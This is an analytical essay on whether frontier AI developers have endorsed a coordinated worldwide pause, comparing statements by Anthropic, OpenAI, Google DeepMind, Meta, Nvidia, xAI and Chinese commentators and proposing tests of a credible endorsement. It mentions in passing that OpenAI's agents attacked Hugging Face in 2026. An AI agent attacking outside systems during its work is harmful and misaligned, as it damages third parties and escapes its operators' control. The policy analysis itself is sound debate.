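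AI developers came closest to jointly promising a halt at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. But each company would set its own limits and judge its own models, so any halt could be local, with one company stopping while the other fifteen carried on.

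### Anthropic

In January 2026, Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." But Amodei thought an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

Anthropic's fullest statement came on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that slowing AI to gain time would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively, and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A meaningful halt would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the halt,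 what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did, but did not offer to do so first. Favaro and Clark wrote that a halt by one laboratory "accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. Anthropic promised to research verification and organise talks with policymakers and other companies.

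In a September essay, Amodei called for slowing down now. In November he wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

"Infeasible" is consistent with the June statement, since Favaro and Clark had also written that nobody could yet verify a halt. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply if China verifiably stopped too, which is the case the June statement was about. His other two reasons remain, but they are weak objections to a temporary halt. A one-year halt would delay the benefits of AI without giving them up. And someone can believe that people can build AI safely and still think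 they need more time to do it, which is Amodei's own argument for pacing.

The two statements are consistent if Amodei meant that he opposes stopping today, or stopping for good. They are consistent even if he would dislike a halt that bound everyone, because Anthropic could keep its June promise to "slow down or temporarily pause" by slowing down without pausing. Zvi suspects that Amodei would still oppose a full pause if every relevant party joined, and wants him to say so plainly. Until he does, it seems fairest to say that Anthropic expects to respond if others halt, but has not said that it wants them to.

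In the parenthesis, Amodei makes a separate, local promise. Like the commitment the company dropped in February, it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it would take effect only if Anthropic's leaders changed their minds about whether safe AI is possible, and no written requirement would trigger it.

### OpenAI

Altman began talking about pacing AI again in July 2026. In the Financial Times, he proposed a US-led international forum, again modelled on the atomic energy agency. Axios reported that the forum would certify countries and companies, and that those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. After the attack on Hugging Face, he told reporters in Washington that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials. Axios also reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement that month.

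OpenAI then endorsed the statement as a company. It wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools for doing so. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, said the company's view was that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, rather than individual laboratories. That view is a reason to prepare for government action, but it also lets a company continue at full speed until a government acts.

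On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a more worried essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that nobody is prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. According to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is a promise of local restraint, and OpenAI would decide when it is needed.

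In a separate post about its progress, OpenAI wrote that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". It also reported that in mid-August, the month it announced its slowdown, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Research as a whole clearly hadn't stopped, though the figure doesn't show how fast the models improved.

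Days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) presents this alongside other executives' statements. Lehane's "or stop" is the closest OpenAI has come to discussing a worldwide halt, though he was addressing how to decide on one rather than whether to have one.

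Altman answered Amodei by agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express, and he committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators as well. But he wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Progress would still be rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. Under this approach, AI development would slow as a side effect of more careful work. A developer that reduced those costs could speed up again, which the speed limits Amodei proposed in November wouldn't allow.

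### Google DeepMind

In another Davos interview that January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company were willing to join. His reply, "I think so," is the most quoted answer on a worldwide halt.

The rest of his answer, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes at length, was less direct. He described an international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the world's best scientists would take the final steps to human-level AI together. That would be a slower, more careful way of building it. He also said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the world agreed at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

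Robert Wright, whose newsletter the post quotes, thought this was easy for Hassabis to say because nobody expects all the other companies to agree. That is fair, but the answer still matters because Hassabis could have repeated his 2023 argument that a long moratorium could make the race worse. The two positions are compatible if he meant a short pause close to the most dangerous stage.

In July Hassabis published a practical proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the funding. At first, developers whose models scored above certain capability thresholds would volunteer new models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier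 models, including foreign ones, would have to pass them before being offered in the American market.

Hassabis wrote that the scheme could become stricter if necessary and could extend to coordinating a slowdown among the frontier laboratories. He didn't specify what would make a slowdown necessary, who would decide or how long it could last. The proposal would appeal to people who want the option to slow down, but it doesn't go as far as his answer in Davos. It would clearly stop only the release of a model that fails its tests.

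When Amodei published his plan in September, Hassabis replied that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". His reply didn't include a commitment like Altman's to admit embedded evaluators.

### What employees signed

The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", is the broadest evidence of what people inside these companies think. Amodei signed, as did many of the most senior researchers, including Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of safety, Anca Dragan. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted a count from the first evening, when 546 people at Anthropic had signed, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Those were about 10%, 3% and 2% of the companies' workforces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

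Signatories disagreed about whether AI development might eventually need to slow down or stop. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, and should prepare for both. An OpenAI colleague who writes as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

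Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording still played down the danger. So the statement doesn't show that 1,200 AI workers want a halt, or that they would all oppose one.

### Musk and Microsoft

xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the one leading American developer conspicuously missing from the signatures. Musk himself had signed the 2023 letter calling for an immediate pause, and he launched xAI as a rival to OpenAI that same year. It has since become part of his rocket company SpaceX. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

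Musk could reply that after the letter failed, staying out of the race would have left it to others. In September 2026 he reposted Amodei's essay and added, "Dario is right." He announced no slowdown at xAI. He had suggested in an interview with the Economist that summer that the heads of the major laboratories meet to discuss safety, and that each company give its competitors a week or two to test a new model. Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, as Musk pointed out, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them.

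Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he didn't propose a halt. He didn't want a handful of entities to control the process, and asked that other countries, other fields and academia have a role. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the aim of developing advanced AI safely but didn't propose a halt either. His main complaint was that Anthropic treats Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes AI more dangerous.

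### Meta and Nvidia

In September, Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, at whatever pace that requires, and can do so on its own. He also wrote that AI companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. He would therefore accept a local slowdown by a company that thought it needed one.

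Liability is a good incentive to prevent ordinary accidents but a poor one to prevent a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue. Zuckerberg also doesn't mention what the July statement described as intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. His chief scientist and Meta's director of alignment and risk had both signed that statement.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces were already enough and "we don't need any new laws". He said each company should take its time until it is confident that the market will appreciate what it releases. Customers can punish a company for an unreliable product, but the attack on Hugging Face happened before there was a product to reject. Nvidia also sells most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, so a long halt would probably cost it a lot of money. That commercial interest doesn't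 make Huang wrong, and Anthropic's commercial interests don't make Amodei wrong either.

### Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers have said much less. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, have made no widely reported statement for or against a worldwide halt. Alibaba's 2025 plan to reach superintelligence suggests that it wasn't preparing to stop, although a company with such a plan could still want everyone to slow down.

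Chinese commentators have been more outspoken. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), published by 虎嗅网 in September 2026, argues that a country that is behind can never catch up if it slows down. It also argues that international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards would fix the current ranking of companies in law. It says China should treat alignment as a skill to master instead of a brake, and use the time while local opposition delays American data centres.

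The same article makes a sharper criticism of Pachocki. By its account, he argued that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models is to defend against other dangerous AI, while also asking everyone to slow down. The article counters that a company that believes both will in practice only keep training. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, but they were short, and its researchers were running more experiments than ever.

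Chinese state media were also hostile to Amodei's plan. The Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of these commentators runs an AI company, but they object mainly to a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and the companies closest behind the leaders have good reason to share that objection.

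### From "option" to "pause" in the headlines

In Anthropic's June statement, Favaro and Clark asked for the ability to slow down or pause AI development, and wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be good. Much of the coverage got this wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause". Moon's *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development* (2026) and Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* were closer, but their titles still presented a request for the option to slow down as a call for a slowdown. Semafor's article did quote the sentence about having the option.

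The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic wanted a plan for a possible pause, and included the company's warning that slowing down alone could backfire. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, repeated the mistaken claim that Anthropic had called on the world's major laboratories to slow or pause. It also noted that the company had filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier.

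A news report also overstated Hassabis's position in July. Semafor reported that he had called for "potentially, a mandated pause" in frontier research, but he had written only about a slowdown and tests that a model would have to pass before release.

These mistakes make later statements look like reversals. Someone who read in June that Anthropic was urging a pause would conclude that Amodei had changed his mind by November, when he wrote that he "continues" to oppose one.

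### Who has endorsed a worldwide halt

The table leaves out statements by individual employees, except for Pachocki and Lehane, who hold senior posts at OpenAI.

| Date | Speaker | Position | Worldwide or local | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk | Halt now, for at least six months | Worldwide | None; he launched xAI that year |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Extinction risk should be a global priority; nothing on halting | Neither | None |
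| May 2024 | Sixteen companies in Seoul | Halt if a model's risks exceed the company's own limits | Local | Promised to publish safety policies |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Would prefer a slower pace | Worldwide | None |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Would advocate a halt if all others joined | Worldwide | None |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Wants the option; expects to slow or halt if others verifiably do | Worldwide | Research and talks on verification |
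| July 2026 | Hassabis | Wants the option to slow down | Frontier laboratories, starting in the US | None |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Want the option to slow down | Worldwide | Endorsed the employees' statement |
| September 2026 | Pachocki | Slow down; OpenAI to hold back when needed | Both | OpenAI had already paused some training |
| September 2026 | Lehane | Wants agreed ways to decide when to slow or stop | Worldwide | Promised to advocate them |
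| September 2026 | Amodei | Slow down now | Local first, then worldwide | Embedded evaluators |
| September 2026 | Altman | Slow down without stopping | Across the industry | Embedded evaluators |
| September 2026 | Hassabis, Musk | Agree with Amodei's direction | Not specified | None |
| September 2026 | Nadella | Supports pacing with broad representation | Worldwide | None |
| September 2026 | Zuckerberg | Opposes a coordinated slowdown | Each company sets its own pace | None |
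| September 2026 | Huang | Opposes new laws and a coordinated slowdown | Each company sets its own pace | None |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Opposes a halt; slow down instead | Worldwide | First steps towards his proposed law |

No frontier developer has called, as a company, for an immediate worldwide halt. Musk is the only current head of a frontier developer who has ever called for one. He called for a six-month halt in 2023, when he was not yet training a frontier model.

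Hassabis and Anthropic have also endorsed a worldwide halt on the condition that everyone else joins. Hassabis, speaking for himself in answer to a hypothetical question, said he thought he would advocate one. Anthropic wrote that it expected to take part but kept the option of slowing down instead, and its chief executive has since called pausing undesirable. OpenAI wants governments to be able to decide on a halt and hasn't said whether it would support one.

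## Whether developers should endorse a worldwide halt

Suppose the leaders of an AI company believe a worldwide halt would be better than the present race. They don't expect one soon, and they think stopping alone would achieve little. Should they say publicly that they favour a worldwide halt while they go on building more capable models?

A company can endorse a worldwide halt without first stopping its own work. The question of whether it should do so arises only if its leaders think a halt would be best.

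### Endorsing a halt while building

This looks like hypocrisy to many people. After Anthropic's June 2026 statement, David Sacks mocked the company for warning that self-improving AI could end humanity and then racing ahead. "You want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, according to Outlook Business.

But a company can consistently say "we would stop if everyone did" and "we will not stop alone", because the two statements are about different situations. Each country in the earlier stag hunt example could truthfully say both. Likewise, a trawler owner can want a fishing quota and keep fishing until the quota binds the other boats.

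Pachocki took a similar position in September. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but stressed that he wasn't saying that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. His essay is one of the few places where a developer so plainly separates its own strategy from what would be right collectively.

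Consistency doesn't justify continuing to build, though. A company in the race adds to the danger and to the pressure on its rivals, so it needs a separate argument that its presence does more good than harm. If it has none, Sacks' jibe is fair, but the company still has just as much reason to tell people how they could end the race.

Endorsing a halt is also different from promising to join one. A company that would cheat on a halt if it could, as in a prisoner's dilemma, can honestly endorse a treaty with strong inspections, but it can't honestly promise to stop as soon as its rivals do.

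### What honesty requires

In April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's letter, a public request called on the leading laboratories to publish their views on a pause. According to the request, neither OpenAI, DeepMind nor Anthropic was known to have issued a statement responding to the letter. Seven DeepMind researchers had signed it, but nobody at Anthropic and probably none of OpenAI's research scientists had.

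The request was modest. A laboratory could reply that it opposed a pause or was unsure. If it thought speaking would spoil an attempt at coordination, it could say that it was staying silent for now and indicate when it hoped to say more.

Leahy and Gabe, two founders of the small AI company Conjecture, were much less forgiving in an October 2023 essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people, including heads of AI companies, say privately that a saner world would stop AI progress, but publicly support only milder measures. They called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They argued that it also hurt people who called for a halt, who kept hearing that they were a minority and that most experts saw an acceptable way to continue.

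Some readers objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, without deceiving anyone. That seems right, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Another reader feared that people would start treating honest disagreement as dishonesty, since many who stay silent may not believe a halt would be best.

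Even so, a company that knows more about the danger than legislators do should answer their questions fully. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world".

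One of the essay's readers called this a lie of omission. That is harsh, since Altman signed the statement on extinction risk two weeks later. But his answer was much vaguer than his earlier writing, and senators deciding whether to act needed the clearer version.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) acknowledges that AI developers have a responsibility to be clear about their policy positions and how they promote them. By that standard, OpenAI should say whether it would support a worldwide halt.

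### What governments and rivals could learn

Officials who hear only that each company is building AI safely may assume that the industry sees no need for a halt, and that any halt would have to apply to the United States alone. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His objection applies only to a halt that leaves China out. If every leading American company said it would accept a halt that also bound China, officials would have a stronger reason to ask Beijing about one.

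Frank statements can get politicians' attention. That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Lawmakers from both parties responded, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

A company's assurances about its own models also don't cover the danger from other companies' models. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". But that depends on the choices of every developer. Suppose five companies build equally powerful systems. One has cut its chance of causing a catastrophe to 1%, while the other four each have a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is about 19%. Eliminating the careful company's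 risk entirely would lower that total by less than one percentage point.

A company that is confident in its own safety work can still have a strong reason to endorse a worldwide halt. If it tells the public only that it builds AI safely, it covers the 1% risk from its own AI but omits the 19% risk from other developers' AI.

Endorsements could also help companies coordinate. The 2023 request suggested that a laboratory might say it would support a pause under certain conditions, or would pause if a named rival agreed to certain terms. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did, but none knows this about the others, so all three keep building. If they publish their conditions, they can see that a joint halt is possible, and none has to go first.

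The developers' conditions have to be compatible, though. Anthropic has said it expects to respond if its rivals verifiably stop or slow down, while OpenAI wants democratic processes to set the pace. If Anthropic waits for OpenAI and OpenAI waits for a government, neither stops. Publishing the conditions would at least make this deadlock obvious and show governments what they need to do.

### When a company disagrees, or fears losing influence

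A company that sincerely believes a worldwide halt would do more harm than good shouldn't endorse one, but it should explain its view. It would help to say whether it thinks a halt would be bad even if everyone complied, or would be good but is unlikely to happen. Campaigners mainly object to people who hold the second view and say only that they oppose a halt.

Christiano (2023) made these distinctions in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. Leahy and Gabe had singled out his silence on a halt as the most conspicuous, but his post appeared at almost the same time as their essay. He supported policies in which a company states what would make it stop. He also wrote that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that covered hardware would reduce the risk further, though it would have major downsides. He was unsure whether a pause only in the West would help if chip production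 continued. He thought companies could defensibly continue for the time being if they had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to growing danger.

Christiano estimated that very good company policies, backed by international regulation, might cut the risk tenfold. But he accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a remaining 1% risk of extinction "responsible". One reader, much less hopeful about any halt, estimated that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. Someone with that view could still favour a treaty, but would have less reason to use political influence on it.

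Other readers disagreed about how forcefully to say that a global pause would be best. One wanted to say it as publicly as possible, because people might take "responsible scaling" to mean that continuing to scale was as safe as possible. Another agreed that a good enough pause would work but feared a purity test in which scientists had to endorse the most extreme policy. That reader compared this to making climate scientists say that ending capitalism would solve climate change, which would not help their cause.

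The discussion produced a sensible compromise. People who write detailed policy proposals could say that a global pause would be ideal and then explain why they are proposing something else. They wouldn't have to make it a slogan. Policymakers would then be much less likely to mistake a second-best proposal for what its writers consider best, and the writers would probably lose little influence.

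It is hard to tell how much influence companies gain by asking for less than a halt. Amodei asked for pacing, and Trump still rejected the idea. Yet Trump and the companies signed voluntary commitments later that month, so the milder request may have achieved something. What is attainable also changes over time. In June, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall said that Anthropic's proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently, according to Outlook Business.

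Another worry about the 2023 request was that a company might write its answer to please investors and then feel bound by it, so a poor argument against a halt could become permanent policy. Companies could reduce this danger by stating what evidence would change their minds and at what point they would stop even if nobody else did.

### Who should decide

OpenAI's preference for democratic decisions is a good reason for companies not to impose a worldwide halt themselves, but it does little to justify silence about whether they want one. A company that testifies in favour of a law still leaves the vote to legislators, and companies already lobby governments about AI.

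The concern that AI executives already have too much influence is legitimate. Karpf takes Amodei's warnings seriously but wants society to stop entrusting him with so much power. Someone who shares that concern could welcome a developer's clear endorsement of a halt as evidence and still refuse to let the company write the treaty. Governments would also need to hear from independent researchers and the public, especially about when to resume development.

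### Free publicity, or a way to stay ahead

Marcus was the harshest critic of Anthropic's June statement. He said the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, and called the statement a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to Outlook Business.

The timing made this easy to believe. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares and had recently become the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion, as Fortune reported. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had raised the idea of a slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within a fortnight.

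Warnings about safety can help sell shares. In September the analyst Carolina Milanesi said that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's "safety credibility", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. India's Business Standard welcomed the companies' calls for restraint in *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), but suspected the companies of "performative virtue signalling".

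However, these statements carried some commercial risk. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the two companies' pledges to slow down worried some of their startup customers. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false. Amodei could believe that AI is dangerous and also know that saying so helps his company.

Critics also suspect the companies of using safety rules to protect their lead. Vice President JD Vance said their requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Foreign governments have some reason for suspicion too, because Anthropic favoured tighter export controls to protect the American advantage in computing power in a post about AI leadership in 2028.

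Whether a worldwide halt would protect the leading developer depends on where governments set the limit. If the limit is the leader's current level, rivals can catch up while the leader cannot advance. If the limit is well below that level, the leader keeps a model that nobody else may reproduce. A company that endorses a halt should therefore say where it would put the limit and whether it would stop using any models that exceed it.

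A company should learn less from a rival's endorsement of a halt if an insincere rival would readily make the same one. Suppose the company thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival would really stop, which is below the roughly 49% required in the stag hunt example. If sincere companies are twice as likely as insincere ones to endorse a halt, an endorsement should raise the estimate to about 57%, which is enough. If both are equally likely to endorse one, the estimate should stay at 40%.

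So the objection that endorsements are empty talk is mainly a reason to ask for more specific ones. An endorsement is informative if a company that didn't mean it would be reluctant to make it.

### Making an endorsement credible

A credible endorsement should meet five tests:

- It states what would trigger the halt, so that the company can't keep waiting for a vaguer or stronger sign.
- It gives terms for resuming, so that others can judge whether the halt would be too short or might never end.
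- The company accepts inspections by people it doesn't control.
- Its lobbyists support the same policy in private as its executives do in public.
- The company bears some cost for its position before a halt begins.

A company could meet these tests without stopping alone. It could promise to stop all training above a stated size within 30 days of its main rivals agreeing to do the same. It could let inspectors check its records, name the safety evidence it would need before resuming, and pay for work on verification now. It could also lobby for a treaty on those terms while it continued to develop AI.

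No frontier developer has endorsed a worldwide halt in such detail. The closest statements come from three companies: Anthropic in June, OpenAI in June and September, and Google DeepMind in January, when Hassabis answered a question in Davos.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rivals verifiably slow or stop | Slow down "when needed" | All other leading companies join |
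| Terms for resuming | None | Shared safety standards, not yet specified | None |
| Inspection | Wants verification; has admitted evaluators | Wants outside enforcement; has promised to admit evaluators | Later proposed outside testing |
| Matching lobbying | Partly, for testing and pacing | Doubtful on outside audits | Partly, for safety standards |
| Cost borne | Some training pauses | Some training pauses | None announced for this purpose |

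Anthropic's trigger is the most useful because rivals can see from it what they could do to get a response. But Anthropic didn't supply the other terms it said a credible pause needs, and it kept the option of slowing down instead of pausing.

Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. They also set out OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher, and hoped that AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The two aims can be compatible, but Altman and Pachocki didn't say what would make OpenAI pause its work on the automated researcher.

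Pachocki came closer to giving terms for resuming development when he said in September that he hoped for slowdowns until developers had common safety standards. He wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce those standards, but he didn't say how safe a model would have to be. Hassabis answered more directly about a worldwide halt in Davos, but he didn't give a safety threshold or a way to resume.

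All three companies have shown some openness to outside checks. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help confirm that training had stopped, if they had enough access and could report what they found. The testing Hassabis proposed in July would focus on models before release, so it would be less useful for detecting secret training. None of these arrangements yet lets China check an American company.

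Amodei promised in June that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposed law on testing frontier models. That matches his support for regulation, but it isn't lobbying for a halt. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI was opposing an enforcement method that its own chief scientist recommends. Hassabis asked the US government for a standards body, which fits his interest in minimum standards but goes no further.

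It is also hard to judge how much developers lose by slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer, but mainly to fix urgent safety problems. Altman put off OpenAI's share sale until 2027, citing safety, but the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready before then, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. TechRadar noted that when the companies backed Amodei's call for pacing in September, none named a future model that it would delay.

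## Why endorsements have been rare

By December 2026 only Hassabis and Anthropic had said anything close to "we would stop if everyone else did", and no frontier developer was asking for an immediate worldwide halt. There are at least seven possible explanations. Several can be true at once, but each leads you to expect something different:

| Explanation | What you would expect to see |
|---|---|
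| Leaders doubt that a halt would help | They argue against halts openly, even halts that bind everyone |
| Customers and investors would punish it | Companies go quiet before selling shares and speak more freely if they put a sale off |
| Antitrust law makes joint limits risky | Companies avoid promises to each other but still ask for a law |
| Governments would be angry | Statements cool after officials attack them |
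| AI companies attract people who want to build AI | Staff are no keener on a halt than their leaders, and those who change their minds leave |
| Each company waits for another to speak first | Once one speaks, others soon follow |
| Until recently there was little to do with the time | Support grows once models are worth studying |

The summer of 2026 is the best test so far, because so much changed in a few months. AI sped up AI research, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic prepared to sell shares, and OpenAI postponed its own share sale. Leaders' statements became much more supportive over the same period, but mostly of pacing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that the companies had settled on "pacing" as a milder term, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Any explanation has to cover both why leaders began to support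 slowing down and why they didn't endorse a halt.

### Doubts about a halt

Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, but he now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Both of his reasons for changing his mind date from the summer of 2026, which supports his account. However, the value of studying current models can't explain why he still opposes a halt, because a halt would give researchers even longer to study them.

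He relies for that on doubts about halts themselves, and in November he called halts infeasible and undesirable. Zuckerberg and Huang reject even a coordinated slowdown. Sincere doubt is probably a large part of why endorsements have been rare, although leaders whose real concern was money would also have a reason to express such doubts.

Fear of AI doesn't necessarily lead to support for a halt. In September Altman said it was "unacceptable" to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Yet he asked for pacing rather than a halt. He may think that pacing would reduce the risk enough, or that a halt is unachievable.

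### Revenue and share sales

A company that stopped alone would soon lose customers. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors.

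A worldwide halt would remove this problem, because no rival would have a newer model to sell, but it would create another. Models that anyone can download trail the best paid models by only about four months, so they could soon catch up during a halt and push prices down. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of the same amount of AI work, at the same quality, fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026, halving roughly every four months. At that rate, it would fall by about 85% during a one-year halt. But a Morningstar analyst said that total spending on AI wouldn't shrink even after a 90% price cut, as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. A worldwide halt might therefore harm revenue much less than companies fear.

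A worldwide halt would hurt investors' hopes for Anthropic by forbidding the plan the company was asking them to fund. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core plan in the prospectus is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Zvi also concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own. This is one commentator's reading, but the prospectus deserves some weight because a company can be sued for misleading investors in one.

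Investors have limited power over Anthropic because its founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share. In June the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. It has committed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly in contracts it can't cancel. If it spread these payments evenly, its savings would cover two to three years of them with no revenue. Anthropic could survive a short halt, though its share price might not recover quickly.

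The timing of Anthropic's statements counts against the simplest financial explanation, that talk of slowing down scares investors badly enough to keep companies silent. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and three days later published its statement about pausing if others did. In September, Amodei called for slowing down about a month before Anthropic was due to start marketing its shares.

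OpenAI put off its own share sale but didn't go further than Anthropic. The delay is also weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. Altman told Fortune that safety made 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. But OpenAI's finance chief had told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027, and noted that it had raised $122 billion in March. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, according to Exame (2026) in *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (roughly, "Altman says a 2026 OpenAI share sale would be 'reckless'"). One consideration then was the share sale of Musk's SpaceX, whose stock had risen and then plunged.

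Money better explains why companies spoke warmly of pacing AI development but not of halting it. Companies can present pacing to investors as prudence, since they would keep releasing better models and wouldn't fall behind rivals who also slowed. A halt is much harder to present that way. Amodei called stopping undesirable in November, the month Anthropic went public, which is consistent with commercial caution but also with what he had written for years about the benefits of AI.

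### What competitors may not agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, a test known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and that a joint pause looks like one.

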